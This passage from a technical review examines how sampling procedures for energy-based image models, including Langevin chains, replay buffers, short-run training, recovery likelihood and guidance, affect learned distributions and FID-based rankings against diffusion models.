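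The chains have to start from real samples, because chains that start at the centre of each mode can miss part of the distribution. Koehler and Vuong give the example of an equal mixture of two Gaussians in d dimensions, both centred at zero, with variances 1 and 2 in every direction. Nearly all of the probability lies close to two shells, of radius √d and √(2d). For a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072, the radii are about 55 and 78. Chains that start at the centre fill the inner shell but need a time exponential in d to reach the outer one, so they miss half the distribution. About half of the chains that start from data begin on the outer shell.

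The number of examples and steps this theorem requires grows quickly with the number of peaks. *Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization* (2024) improves the result by showing that about k/ε² examples are enough for k peaks and an error of ε. Both results concern samplers that approximately preserve the right distribution, so they don't directly cover image samplers at temperatures near zero, which would still lose variety within each peak.

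Starting chains from data is useful for generating samples but hides errors in the model. If a model gives 10% of its probability to a mode that holds half of the data, chains that start from data and do not move between modes will still put half of their samples there. The recall of these samples then partly measures the training set. In the extreme case, a sampler that takes no steps returns training images and gets an almost perfect FID. A score from such chains is hard to interpret without knowing how far they moved from their starting images.

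Du and Mordatch started chains at real images to test whether the model has modes near them. Chains that started at test images barely moved, and the depicted object changed in only about 10% of cases. When chains started at corrupted test images, the same number of steps usually repaired the picture, and the object changed in about 30% of cases. The repairs make it less likely that the intact images barely changed only because the sampler was too weak to move them. The test is decent evidence of low-energy regions near real images, but it doesn't show whether chains started from noise would find those regions, or how much probability the model gives them.

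### Replay buffers and other remedies

A replay buffer is a store of earlier samples from which new chains can start. During training, Du and Mordatch kept 10,000 images in theirs and started 95% of chains from it and the rest from uniform noise. They also used a buffer when generating images from the finished model. Each image then builds on the steps that earlier chains took, so the sampler can tolerate more noise and slower movement between modes.

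A buffer makes chains longer but doesn't make them mix. If no stored image lies in some mode's basin, only fresh noise or a rare crossing can reach that mode. Images with a common ancestor may also resemble each other, and 50,000 of them would then be less varied than images from 50,000 independent chains. The evaluation of TEM adds no fresh noise after the first 5,000 chains, although changing the class labels pushes stored states towards new regions. Du and Mordatch similarly switched labels early in sampling from their class-conditional models to increase diversity.

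For their CIFAR-10 model without class labels, Du and Mordatch found that exploring the modes took a very long time, so they tried sampling jointly from the last ten saved snapshots of the network. This improved FID from 40.58 to 38.2 and the Inception Score from 6.02 to 6.78, plausibly because the modes shift during training and chains stuck in one snapshot can move in another. But the improved scores are for ten sets of weights used together, so they are only weak evidence about whether the final network has all the modes.

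Du and colleagues instead changed the images during sampling. After every 20 Langevin steps, they applied a random combination of colour changes, horizontal flips, rescaling and blurring. A mirror image can look similar to the original to a person but differ so much in pixel values that small Langevin steps would be unlikely to reach it. The sampler accepts every change without a Metropolis–Hastings test, so its samples are not guaranteed to follow the model's distribution, however long it runs. For instance, if the model assigns higher probability to text that reads from left to right, the flips will keep producing mirrored text, and the Langevin steps that follow may not undo it.

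Nijkamp and colleagues tried to make the chains mix properly. They trained a flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into images, and then trained an energy function to correct the flow's errors. Their chains move in the flow's noise space, where the distribution is close to a single Gaussian and has fewer barriers. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method related to Langevin dynamics that gives each chain momentum.

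The mixing test ran 64 chains for 2,000 steps on a model of photographed house numbers and compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. The Gelman–Rubin statistic, which summarizes this comparison, is close to 1 when all the chains cover the same regions, and values below 1.2 suggest approximate convergence. The average was 1.13 in the noise space, while chains in pixel space failed the test. The correlation between a chain's current and earlier states disappeared within 200 steps in the noise space but remained high in pixel space.

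If chains mix, the starting point should stop mattering. Nijkamp and colleagues tested this by collecting samples from a single very long chain. FID was 97.51 for the first 1,000 samples and 48.72 for the first 10,000, close to the 48.01 they got from many separate chains. Part of the drop occurs because FID is higher for smaller samples, but the close match at 10,000 is good evidence that one starting point was enough. The method's images were not very good, though, with an FID of 78.12 on CIFAR-10, far worse than the 40.58 that Du and Mordatch got from chains that barely mix. Nijkamp and colleagues accept the lower quality for now because they consider mixing crucial for other uses of the energy function, such as detecting unusual inputs.

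## Training a model through a short sampler

The chains that mixed best in the previous section gave worse images than Du and Mordatch's chains, which barely mix. The chains came from different models, but a more accurate sampler can give worse samples even when the weights stay the same. Researchers usually train energy-based models using samples from short chains, and training adjusts the weights to compensate for the errors of those chains. The weights still compensate for these errors after a more accurate sampler removes them.

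### The likelihood gradient

Maximum likelihood training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the training images as probable as possible. For one image, log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, and both terms depend on θ. Differentiating the second gives

∂ log Z/∂θ = (1/Z) ∫ −(∂E(x)/∂θ) exp(−E(x)) dx = −⟨∂E/∂θ⟩_p,

where ⟨·⟩_p is an average over the model distribution p. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore

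⟨∂E/∂θ⟩_p − ⟨∂E/∂θ⟩_data.

A step in this direction lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of samples from p. If p equals the data distribution, the two averages are equal and training can stop.

Drawing exact samples from p is infeasible for images, so the training program runs a short Langevin chain and uses its output instead. The first average is then over the sampler distribution q. The update does not check p directly, so training stops when q agrees with the data, whether or not p does.

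A model with a single weight shows how far apart p and q can end up. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1 and the energy is E(x) = ax²/2. The correct weight is a = 100, since p has standard deviation 1/√a. The sampler starts from noise with standard deviation 1 and takes K noise-free steps with η = 0.0001, each multiplying x by 1 − ηa. Because ∂E/∂a = x²/2, training stops when the samples and the data have the same variance, which requires (1 − ηa)^K = 0.1.

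Training with 10 steps gives a ≈ 2,060, and p has a standard deviation of only 0.022. Training with 100 steps gives a ≈ 228 and a standard deviation of 0.066. The short-run samples have exactly the right spread in both cases, but a perfect sampler for the 10-step model would return samples with less than a quarter of that spread. Running that model's own sampler for 20 steps instead of 10 would shrink the spread to 0.01.

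### Convergent and non-convergent learning

*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (the *Anatomy* paper) studies this effect in networks trained on images. It describes each training update by whether the samples have higher or lower average energy than the training images, and by whether the chains have approximately reached p. Learning is convergent if the chains approximately reach p at every update after an initial period, and non-convergent otherwise.

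The energy difference between the samples and the training images controls the stability of training. When the samples have higher energy, an update widens the difference and makes the energy function steeper, so the next chains descend further. Once the chains reach lower energies than the training images, the updates flatten the function. Steepening and flattening updates tend to alternate within a few batches. A long series of steepening updates could make the gradients grow without limit, and a long series of flattening ones would make the energy function constant.

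This balance doesn't require convergence. If chains start from noise and the sampler adds little noise of its own, the network learns gradients just strong enough to carry a chain from a noise image to a realistic one in the steps available. If r is the average distance moved per step, L is the number of steps and R is the average distance between a noise image and a training image, training settles where rL ≈ R. Doubling the number of steps halves the distance moved in each, so the chains follow much the same nearly straight path and mix no better.

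Low noise causes a different failure when chains start from training images or continue from earlier samples. These chains mostly move towards lower energy, so they easily reach lower energies than the data. The updates that flatten the energy function then dominate, and it drifts towards a constant. Xu (2022), in *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models*, found the same thing when he continued every chain from earlier samples. When he restarted every chain from noise, the long-run samples collapsed onto a few modes. The *Anatomy* paper suggests that Du and Mordatch avoided a flat energy function because they restarted some chains from noise, although they didn't recognise that the restarts had this effect.

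Adding more noise at each sampling step makes convergent learning possible. The noise pushes samples away from realistic images, so the gradient must be strong enough to bring them back. The network therefore has to scale its gradients to the noise, as sampling at T = 1 requires, instead of to the length of the path. If chains start from pure noise, they must also be long, or the gradients will still adapt to the path.

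Experiments on two-dimensional data, where the whole density can be plotted, show the two outcomes. The data had a standard deviation of 0.15 in the narrowest direction. The non-convergent models used 100 steps starting from noise, with σ = 0.01, and the convergent ones used 500 steps starting from stored samples, with σ = 0.125. In both cases η was σ²/2, so the nominal temperature was 1. The non-convergent models' short-run samples matched the true density, but their p was concentrated in much smaller regions. The convergent models' p was close to the true density. The two setups differ in starting point, chain length and noise, so the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

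For images, the paper ran long chains on earlier models, including Du and Mordatch's, and got the same over-saturation that Du and Mordatch had reported. The over-saturated images had much lower energy than real photographs, so p was again concentrated in the wrong regions. This problem wasn't visible in the short-run samples because they looked realistic.

The paper's recipe for realistic long-run samples has four main parts:

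- The program stores 10,000 images, which start as noise, and continues the chains of 100 of them at each update.
- Each chain takes 500 steps per update.
- The noise scale is 0.015, with the step size matched to it.
- The optimiser is plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate, 0.0005. Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the rate for each weight, seemed to interfere with convergence.

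Starting every chain afresh from noise also works, but needs about 20,000 steps per update. A stored image accumulates that many after 40 turns.

Chains of this length on the resulting models stay realistic, but the paper counts a long chain as approximately converged even if it cannot move between modes, provided that it started from data or stored samples. Realistic long-run samples are therefore good evidence about the shape of p around each mode, but much weaker evidence about how p divides its probability among the modes. These samples were also judged by eye, and the paper reports no FID for them.

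### The short-run sampler as a generator

If q fits the data and p does not, one option is to keep q and discard p. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*. They call the usual procedure a "wrong sampler of a wrong model", but argue that the sampler's output is itself a valid model of the data.

Their argument is clearest when the energy is a weighted sum of fixed image features, E(x) = −θ·h(x). The derivative of E with respect to the weights is then −h(x), so training stops when

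⟨h(x)⟩_q = ⟨h(x)⟩_data.

The samples have the same average features as the data, a property statisticians call moment matching. The distribution p with the same weights need not have these averages. It serves as a target that the chain moves towards but never reaches.

Many distributions share the data's average features. The maximum likelihood model, p_ML, is the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Nijkamp and colleagues show that, writing H for entropy,

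KL(q‖p_ML) = H(p_ML) − H(q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. By this measure, the short-run sampler falls short of the best model in the family by exactly the entropy it lacks. They therefore recommend starting from uniform noise, which has the highest entropy, and taking as many steps as one can afford.

Matching averages is only a modest guarantee. The one-weight model above has a single feature, x², so training matches only the variance. If its chains start from uniform noise, the noise-free steps rescale it, so the samples remain uniformly distributed even though the data follow a bell curve. A deep network has far more features, but they change during training, and the result guarantees matching averages only for the features at the final weights. The result also assumes that training converges.

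Treating q as the model has some practical advantages. Without mixing, each final image depends strongly on its starting noise, so the noise works as a code for the image. Nijkamp and colleagues blended two starting points and got smooth transitions between faces. They also searched for starting noise that would reproduce 1,000 held-out images. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared error per pixel was 0.0387, compared with 0.0421 for a variational autoencoder, a standard model that learns such codes. Neither use would be possible with a chain that mixed, because its final image would not depend on its starting noise.

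### Steps in training and steps in sampling

Nijkamp and colleagues also trained separate CIFAR-10 models with different numbers of steps, and sampled each model with the same number of steps used to train it. FID fell from 213 at 5 steps to 64 at 100. The test-time comparison for TEM in the previous section instead kept the weights fixed.

The number of steps was not the only thing that changed. To stabilise training, Nijkamp and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images, and they used more of it for shorter chains. A second experiment varied this noise with the chain length fixed at 100. Combining the two allows a fairer comparison:

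| Steps in training | Noise added to data | FID | FID at 100 steps, same added noise | Steps × average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 213.1 | not tested | 39 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 182.5 | 132.5 | 39 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 92.1 | 83.2 | 44 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 49 |
| 75 | 0.03 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 49 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 49 |

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 improves FID by 119 points overall, but by only 50 if the added noise stays at 0.10. Beyond 25 steps, the extra steps alone improve FID by less than 10 points. Longer chains also contribute indirectly to part of the remaining improvement, because they allow stable training with less added noise.

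The last column supports the *Anatomy* paper's account of learned gradient strength. The number of steps rises twentyfold, but the number of steps times the average gradient rises only from 39 to 49. In the published code, each step moves the image by the full gradient, so this product is roughly the length of the chain's path. The distance from uniform noise to a typical CIFAR-10 image is about 42, if pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

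Sampling with more steps than were used in training can lower image quality. Nijkamp and colleagues trained a model of faces with 100 steps and found that running its chains for longer gave over-saturated images. The best number of sampling steps does not have to match the training number exactly, however. TEM was trained with 40 steps and had its best FID at 60.

### Penalising the gap between q and p

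Du and colleagues tried to keep the two distributions together by adding a penalty to the training loss. It is the divergence from q to p, which, apart from a constant, equals

KL(q‖p) = ⟨E(x)⟩_q + ⟨log q(x)⟩_q.

The penalty is meant to stop the network from learning an energy function that its short chains cannot descend. Its first part is small when the sampler reaches low energies, and its second part is small when the samples are diverse. When calculating the penalty, the program holds fixed the weights that score the samples, so the penalty can change the weights only through their effect on the sampler.

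Both parts need approximations. Differentiating through a whole chain takes a lot of memory, so Du and colleagues differentiate only through the last step. On handwritten digits this gave an FID of 90.5, against 94.9 for the full calculation, which was over three times slower. For the second part, they measure the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbour among 100 earlier samples and reward larger distances. This is a poor estimate of entropy in high dimensions, but they need it only to discourage collapse.

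It is safer to regard the penalty as an addition to contrastive divergence, an older training objective, although Du and colleagues present it as a term that earlier work had wrongly dropped. The objective is KL(data‖p) − KL(q‖p). Because of the minus sign, the part of its exact gradient that acts through q would push q away from p, whereas the penalty pulls q towards p. Lee and colleagues, who reuse the penalty in TEM, call it a regulariser.

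The penalty improved the images. On CIFAR-10, FID fell from 53.8 without the penalty to 32.7 with only the energy part and 25.1 with both parts. Some of this gain comes from stability, because the penalty allowed much longer training. The scores alone therefore don't show that q and p became closer.

A more direct test followed the energy downhill for 1,000 steps. Du and Mordatch's model produced strange colours on CIFAR-10 and random textures on faces, whereas the new model's images still looked natural. The new model also used image transformations during sampling, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The test also covers only energy minima, and at T = 1 a high-dimensional model puts most of its probability at energies well above them. Samples from Du and colleagues' own sampler are no more informative about p, because its stated step size of 500 and noise of 0.001 give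 a nominal temperature of about one billionth.

### Recovery likelihood

Another approach makes the sampling problem easier, so that a short chain has a better chance of converging. Gao and colleagues introduced diffusion recovery likelihood in 2021, and Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood*, describe and extend it. The method adds increasing amounts of noise to the training images and learns an energy function for each noise level. During training, a chain has to recover a less noisy image y from a noisier version x. Ignoring a rescaling of the images, its target is

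p(y|x) ∝ exp(−E(y) − ‖y − x‖²/(2s²)),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise that separates the two levels.

The squared distance keeps the chain near x. Suppose that E has two equally deep wells, at 0 and 6, and that x = 1 and s = 1. The extra term is 0.5 at the first well and 12.5 at the second, which makes the second about 160,000 times less probable, so a chain that never reaches it introduces little error. Chains with x near 6 cover the second well. The extra term contains no weights, so the training update keeps the same form. With exact sampling, the method still recovers the right distribution at each noise level.

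The sampler starts from pure noise and moves down through six noise levels. The original method took 30 Langevin steps at each level. Zhu and colleagues added a second network, the initialiser, which proposes a starting point at each level. It is trained on the images that the Langevin steps produce, so it gradually learns to do part of what they do. This cooperative version needs 15 steps per level and improved the CIFAR-10 FID from 9.58 to 4.31. Some of that improvement came from a better noise schedule, which gave an FID of 6.47 without the initialiser.

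In their main table of step counts, the rows for 15, 8, 5 and 3 steps per level use the same cooperative model, trained with 15 steps, and give FIDs of 4.31, 4.58, 5.37 and 9.67. The row for 30 steps, with an FID of 9.58, uses the original method instead, so the drop in FID from 30 to 15 steps does not measure the effect of halving the steps.

Zhu and colleagues kept the noise scale proportional to 1/√steps as they reduced the number of steps. Since η is half the square of the noise scale, the total step length and the temperature stay the same. This makes the comparison cleaner than one that changes only the number of steps.

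A separate table appears to compare models trained with different numbers of steps. FID was 4.50 with 10 steps per level, 4.31 with 15 and 5.08 with 30. These differences are much smaller than those for short-run models trained from noise, as expected if each chain has less distance to cover and the initialiser covers much of that distance.

The Langevin steps add noise matched to the step size, so their nominal temperature is 1, unlike in TEM or Du and colleagues' model. The complete sampler still departs from the learned distributions because it uses few steps, relies on the initialiser's proposals and finishes with a noise-free cleaning step. Zhu and colleagues made that last step twice the theoretical size because the images looked better.

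### How far recent models have closed the gap

These models have nearly caught up with diffusion models in image quality. On CIFAR-10, a larger version of Zhu and colleagues' model reached an FID of 3.68, against 3.17 for the diffusion model mentioned earlier. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, TEM reached 3.82, which is better than the 5.90 of the best unguided diffusion or flow model that Lee and colleagues list. That model reaches 1.42 with guidance, which pushes samples towards their class label.

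Better images don't prove that p has improved equally. Much of TEM's progress came from aligning the network's internal features on real images with those of a pretrained vision network. In a smaller version of TEM, this alignment lowered FID from 42.8 to 19.9. Lee and colleagues show that images remain recognisable in 120-step chains, but don't report where much longer chains settle. Zhu and colleagues show that their learned density matches a two-dimensional checkerboard. This is encouraging, but a checkerboard is far easier to match than photographs.

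Some evidence suggests that TEM's energy is useful without the sampler. Lee and colleagues used it to distinguish ImageNet photographs from images in four other collections. They measured the probability that a random ImageNet photograph has lower energy than a random image from another collection, where guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.717, compared with 0.598 for the best diffusion baseline, although that baseline did better on one collection. The test measures only how the energy ranks images, so p could do well on it and still give the wrong probability to each mode.

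## How sampler settings change the ranking of models

Changing the sampler settings can reverse a ranking of models, because sampler errors can shift each model's score by a different amount. The same settings can bring one model's samples close to the data and leave another's far away. We can illustrate this with two Gaussian models, whose scores we can calculate exactly.

### A reversal with two Gaussians

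Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Model A matches the data exactly, with variance s² = 1. Model B is too narrow, with s² = 0.25. Both use the same Langevin sampler, with step size η = 0.05 and matched noise, σ² = 0.1, and their chains start from noise with variance 4.

Each step multiplies x by 1 − η/s² and adds independent noise, so the variance v of the samples follows the rule

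v ← (1 − η/s²)²v + σ².

For model A, the variance update is v ← 0.9025v + 0.1, which settles at 1.03. For model B, it is v ← 0.64v + 0.1, which settles at 0.28. The means stay at zero, so the one-dimensional Fréchet distance to the data is (√v − 1)².

| Steps | Variance, A | Variance, B | Distance, A | Distance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.535 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.32 | 0.199 | 0.188 |
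| 11 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 0.168 | 0.200 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 0.0005 | 0.224 |

After four steps, the distance for model B, the wrong model, is about 1/200 of the distance for model A, the right one. Model B leads through step 10, and model A leads from step 11 onwards.

Model A scores badly at first only because its chains still carry the wide starting noise. Model B's steeper energy pulls its chains in faster, and their variance happens to be close to 1 at step 4, on its way down to 0.28. At that step, the sampler's error, which makes the samples too wide, nearly cancels the model's error, which makes them too narrow.

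Using identical settings for both models doesn't make the comparison fair, because the same step size moves x 5% of the way to the centre in model A and 20% in model B. The ranking also depends on the starting point. If every chain starts at zero, both models' samples are too narrow at first, and model A ranks higher from the second step onward.

Longer chains correct the ranking here because the noise matches the step size, but they would not do so at the wrong temperature. Take a third model, C, which is too wide, with variance 4. At an effective temperature of T = 0.25 and with small steps, C's samples settle at a variance of 1, for a distance of zero, while model A's settle at 0.25, for a distance of 0.25. C therefore wrongly ranks above A however long the chains run. This case is closer to practice, since most of the image samplers discussed above run far below T = 1.

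With images, nobody can calculate the correct order in this way. If a pair of models ranks differently under two settings, at least one ranking is wrong about the models, but the scores alone don't show which.

### How each score responds to sharpening

Lowering a sampler's temperature makes individual samples more typical and the set less varied. Extra low-noise steps can have the same effect. So can guidance in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in stages. Guidance compares the network's output with and without the class label and exaggerates the difference; a scale of 1 means no exaggeration. All of these changes sharpen the samples, but sharpening affects the scores in different ways.

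The Inception Score usually rises, because the classifier's growing confidence outweighs any loss of variety between classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The score is then 1.7. If sharpening raises that probability to 0.9, the score becomes 5.8. If two of the ten classes also disappear, the score is still 5.0. When the evaluator chooses the class labels, as in most ImageNet tests, whole classes rarely disappear, so the score loses even less.

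This supports Du and Mordatch's warning that Langevin sampling inflates the Inception Score. Their own CIFAR-10 results also fit it. The ten-snapshot version of their energy-based model had an Inception Score of 6.78, higher than the 6.40 of DCGAN and the 6.50 of WGAN-GP, which both generate an image in a single pass. By FID, where lower is better, the energy-based model ranks last, with 38.2 against 37.11 for DCGAN and 36.4 for WGAN-GP. The two scores could disagree for other reasons, so these results are only weak evidence that Langevin sampling inflated the Inception Score.

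FID typically improves with mild sharpening and then gets worse. Suppose the data have standard deviation 1 in each of two features, and a model gets the first right but has standard deviation 2 in the second. Sampling at temperature T with small steps multiplies both by √T, so the Fréchet distance is

(√T − 1)² + (2√T − 1)².

The flawed model's score is 1 at T = 1, falls to 0.2 at T = 0.36 and rises towards 2 as T approaches zero. At T = 0.36, its best temperature, the feature that the model had right is 40% too narrow. A perfect model would score 0.32 at that temperature, so it would rank below the flawed model, whose score of 0.2 is better.

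*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) tests this explanation by applying increasing truncation to StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of the face generator described earlier. The reference set was the generator's own untruncated images, so sharpening had no errors to remove. FID rose from 5.97 without truncation to 6.97, 22.13 and 57.89 as truncation became stronger. When a different generator, BigGAN, was compared with real photographs, FID was best at mild truncation and rose under stronger truncation.

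Diffusion models follow the same pattern. Chen generated images from six ImageNet classes with DiT-XL/2, a transformer-based diffusion model, at guidance scales of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and FID was lowest at a scale of 2.

The best scale also depends on how the sampler applies guidance. *DiffiT* (2023) reports a best scale of 4.6 for 256 by 256 images, using guidance whose strength varied during sampling, and 1.49 for 512 by 512 images, using constant guidance. In both cases, raising the scale further made FID worse.

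The setting with the best score is sometimes at the edge of the tested range. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) varied guidance and step count in MeanFlow, a generator designed to work in very few steps. At every step count, FID improved as the guidance scale fell to 1. The Inception Score instead rose with guidance, as did PickScore, which comes from a network trained to predict which images people prefer. Choosing the scale by FID would therefore give images that people probably like less. The ranking of models by visible quality also followed PickScore more closely than FID. MeanFlow, for example, produced distorted faces despite an FID as low as 3.85.

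Sharpening raises precision and lowers recall, as truncation did in Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' test. In Chen's DiT test, average recall was 0.75 without guidance, and precision was between 0.4 and 0.65. At a guidance scale of 8, precision reached 0.89 and recall fell as low as 0.025. Ranking by recall alone would put the scattered, unguided samples first, while ranking by precision alone would favour the nearly identical samples produced at scale 8.

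### TEM and diffusion models on ImageNet

Lee and colleagues' main results for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels show a reversal in ranking. They compare their energy-based model, TEM-XL, with three diffusion or flow models of similar size. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced the first, DiT. *SiT* (Ma, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) kept DiT's network but changed how it learns to turn noise into images. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) then added a training term, REPA, that aligns the network's features with those of a pretrained vision model, much as TEM's training does.

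| Model | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| TEM-XL, 60 steps | 3.82 | – |
| DiT-XL/2 | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 8.3 | 2.06 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 5.9 | 1.42 |

TEM beats all three models when they run without guidance and loses to all three when they use it. The diffusion weights are the same in both columns, so the sampler alone causes the reversal. Even a mild guidance scale of 1.25 is enough for DiT to beat TEM, with a score of 3.22.

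Lee and colleagues compare TEM with the unguided column, and TEM does run without guidance, making no extra network calls with the class label removed. But unguided results are usually meant to compare models before any diversity has been traded for quality, and TEM's sampler already makes that trade. Lee and colleagues say that its step count and step size act much like guidance. They report TEM's FID at 60 steps, the best of the three step counts in their table, while the diffusion models run with guidance off.

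TEM has no setting that corresponds exactly to "no guidance". The closest is 40 steps, the number used in training, where its FID is 7.63. At that setting TEM still beats plain DiT and SiT but loses to SiT with REPA. When every model uses its sharpening control, TEM loses to all three. TEM therefore beats SiT with REPA only when TEM alone is sharpened.

One objection is that the 40-step images still contain visible noise, so some of the improvement at 60 steps comes from finishing the image and not from giving up diversity. Precision and recall help to separate the two effects:

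| TEM-XL | Precision | Recall | DiT-XL/2 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 0.65 | 0.65 | no guidance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 60 steps | 0.76 | 0.57 | scale 1.25 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 80 steps | 0.81 | 0.51 | scale 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

In each row, DiT has at least as much precision as TEM and more recall. The 60-step setting resembles DiT with a guidance scale of 1.25 more than DiT without guidance. Lee and colleagues took DiT's values from the original paper, so differences of 0.02 could come from how each group computed them, but the recall gaps of 0.05 and 0.06 are less likely to. In the first row, TEM has the better FID (7.63 against 9.62) even though its recall is lower and its precision is no higher.

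Lee and colleagues count 14.5 trillion operations per image for TEM at 60 steps, about half the 29.7 trillion for unguided DiT at 250 steps. Guidance doubles DiT's computation, to about four times TEM's. Faster diffusion samplers would narrow this gap. Neither column of the results table directly shows which model is better for a fixed amount of computation per image.

The guided column has a similar problem, because "with guidance" covers several procedures. With ordinary guidance for both models, REPA improves SiT's FID by 0.26, from 2.06 to 1.80. The table shows an improvement of 0.64 because it lists SiT with REPA at 1.42, which Yu and colleagues obtained by applying guidance only over part of the range of noise levels. That change in sampling accounts for the other 0.38, and it might have helped SiT without REPA as well.

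Guidance also changes how diffusion models rank against each other. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) lists FID with and without guidance for 12 image generators on the same ImageNet task. VA-VAE, a diffusion system with a redesigned image compressor, has a lower (better) FID than SiT with REPA without guidance (2.17 against 5.78), but a higher one with guidance (1.35 against 1.29). DDT rises from ninth place without guidance to third with it. Across the longest-trained version of each model, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order. The paper's own model ranks first in both, with an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it. Text generators can also change rank when the sampling temperature changes.

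### FID's other errors

Even a perfect sampler would leave some errors in a ranking by FID. One comes from the number of images. If C and C_r are the true covariances of the generated and real features, and the evaluator uses N generated and M real images, the squared difference between the two sample means is too large by

Tr(C)/N + Tr(C_r)/M

on average. Errors in the estimated covariances usually add to this. Two sets of real photographs therefore don't score zero. Chen obtained 24.3 when comparing 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with 2,000 others, and 1.99 with 25,000 in each set.

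The first term is larger for a model with more varied samples, so using the same number of images for every model does not remove the problem. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that the bias can reverse rankings at a fixed sample count. According to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026), the bias can materially affect comparisons even at sample sizes used in practice, and removing it often requires generating very many images.

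Because of this bias, someone who tunes a sampler on a few thousand images may choose a slightly sharper setting than they would with 50,000. Chen took the features of 2,500 real images and shrank them 10% towards their mean. This slightly lowered their FID against another 2,500 real images, from 19.50 to 19.43, even though it made the set less diverse.

The choice of feature network causes a separate error. Chen compared the same kind of real CIFAR-10 sets using features from Inception and from DINO, a vision network trained without labels. With 2,500 images per set, the distance was 2.5 with Inception and 76.5 with DINO, so scores from different networks can't be compared directly. Changing the network can also change the ranking of models, since each network responds to different properties of an image. The choice matters more when the images are unlike the photographs Inception was trained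 on. *HistoFID* (2026), for instance, evaluates synthetic microscope images of tissue with Inception and with several networks trained on pathology slides.

FID also compares only the mean and covariance of the features. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites tests showing that Inception features of standard datasets aren't Gaussian, so sets with the same mean and covariance can still differ. Chen adjusted the pixels of 512 noise images until their feature mean and covariance matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of 512 real photographs.

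Smaller choices in the evaluation can matter when scores are close. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* found that generating exactly 50 images per class, instead of drawing labels at random, lowered FID by around 0.1. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, cite earlier findings that image resizing and JPEG compression can shift FID by as much as the improvements papers report. They also cite evidence that FID underrates diffusion models relative to human raters. If FID does not underrate energy-based models equally, this would affect the comparison between TEM and SiT whatever sampler settings each used.

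### When a ranking is robust

Changing the sampler settings won't reverse the ranking of two models if the gap between their scores is larger than the range of scores that the settings can produce. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* measured such ranges for three fixed CIFAR-10 networks: the widely used diffusion models DDPM and EDM, and a small network trained by flow matching, a related method. DDPM's sampler can either add fresh noise at each step or run deterministically.

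| Steps | EDM | DDPM, deterministic | DDPM, fresh noise | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.57 | 38.97 | 59.13 | 41.07 |
| 25 | 5.99 | 21.88 | 29.40 | 39.69 |
| 50 | 3.83 | 17.33 | 20.54 | 41.16 |
| 100 | 3.16 | 15.28 | 15.80 | 42.27 |

EDM's worst FID is half the flow-matching network's best, so no choice among these settings could reverse their order. EDM also beats DDPM at equal step counts, but DDPM with 100 steps beats EDM with 10. At 10 steps, the order of DDPM and the flow-matching network depends on the noise setting, but it is stable from 25 steps onwards.

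The EDM scores come from 25,000 images and the others from 50,000. The smaller sample puts EDM at a disadvantage, so it doesn't cast doubt on EDM's lead. The flow-matching network has about 5 million parameters, compared with 36 million for DDPM and 56 million for EDM, so its poor scores are weak evidence about flow matching as a method.

Error bars alone cannot show that a ranking is robust in this sense. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of a small SiT model with different random seeds and drew ten sets of samples from each. Without guidance, the average FID was 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.44 (about 1.3%) between copies and 0.14 between sample sets from one copy. They advise treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive, which makes the guided scores of 1.13 and 1.15 at the top of the list of 12 models a tie. But a change of sampler settings can reverse a much larger gap,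 such as the one of about 35% between TEM at 3.82 and unguided SiT with REPA at 5.9.

The ranking of the 25 copies changed when Dufour and colleagues tuned the guidance scale for each one. The rank correlation between guided and unguided scores was 0.73, and eight copies moved by at least five places. Sampling noise cannot explain much of this, because after averaging over ten sample sets it is far smaller than the differences between copies, both with and without guidance. Guidance also changed which training settings looked best. Without it, the lowest FID came from the highest learning rate they tried, at which some runs failed altogether. With tuned guidance, the best learning rate was about half as high.

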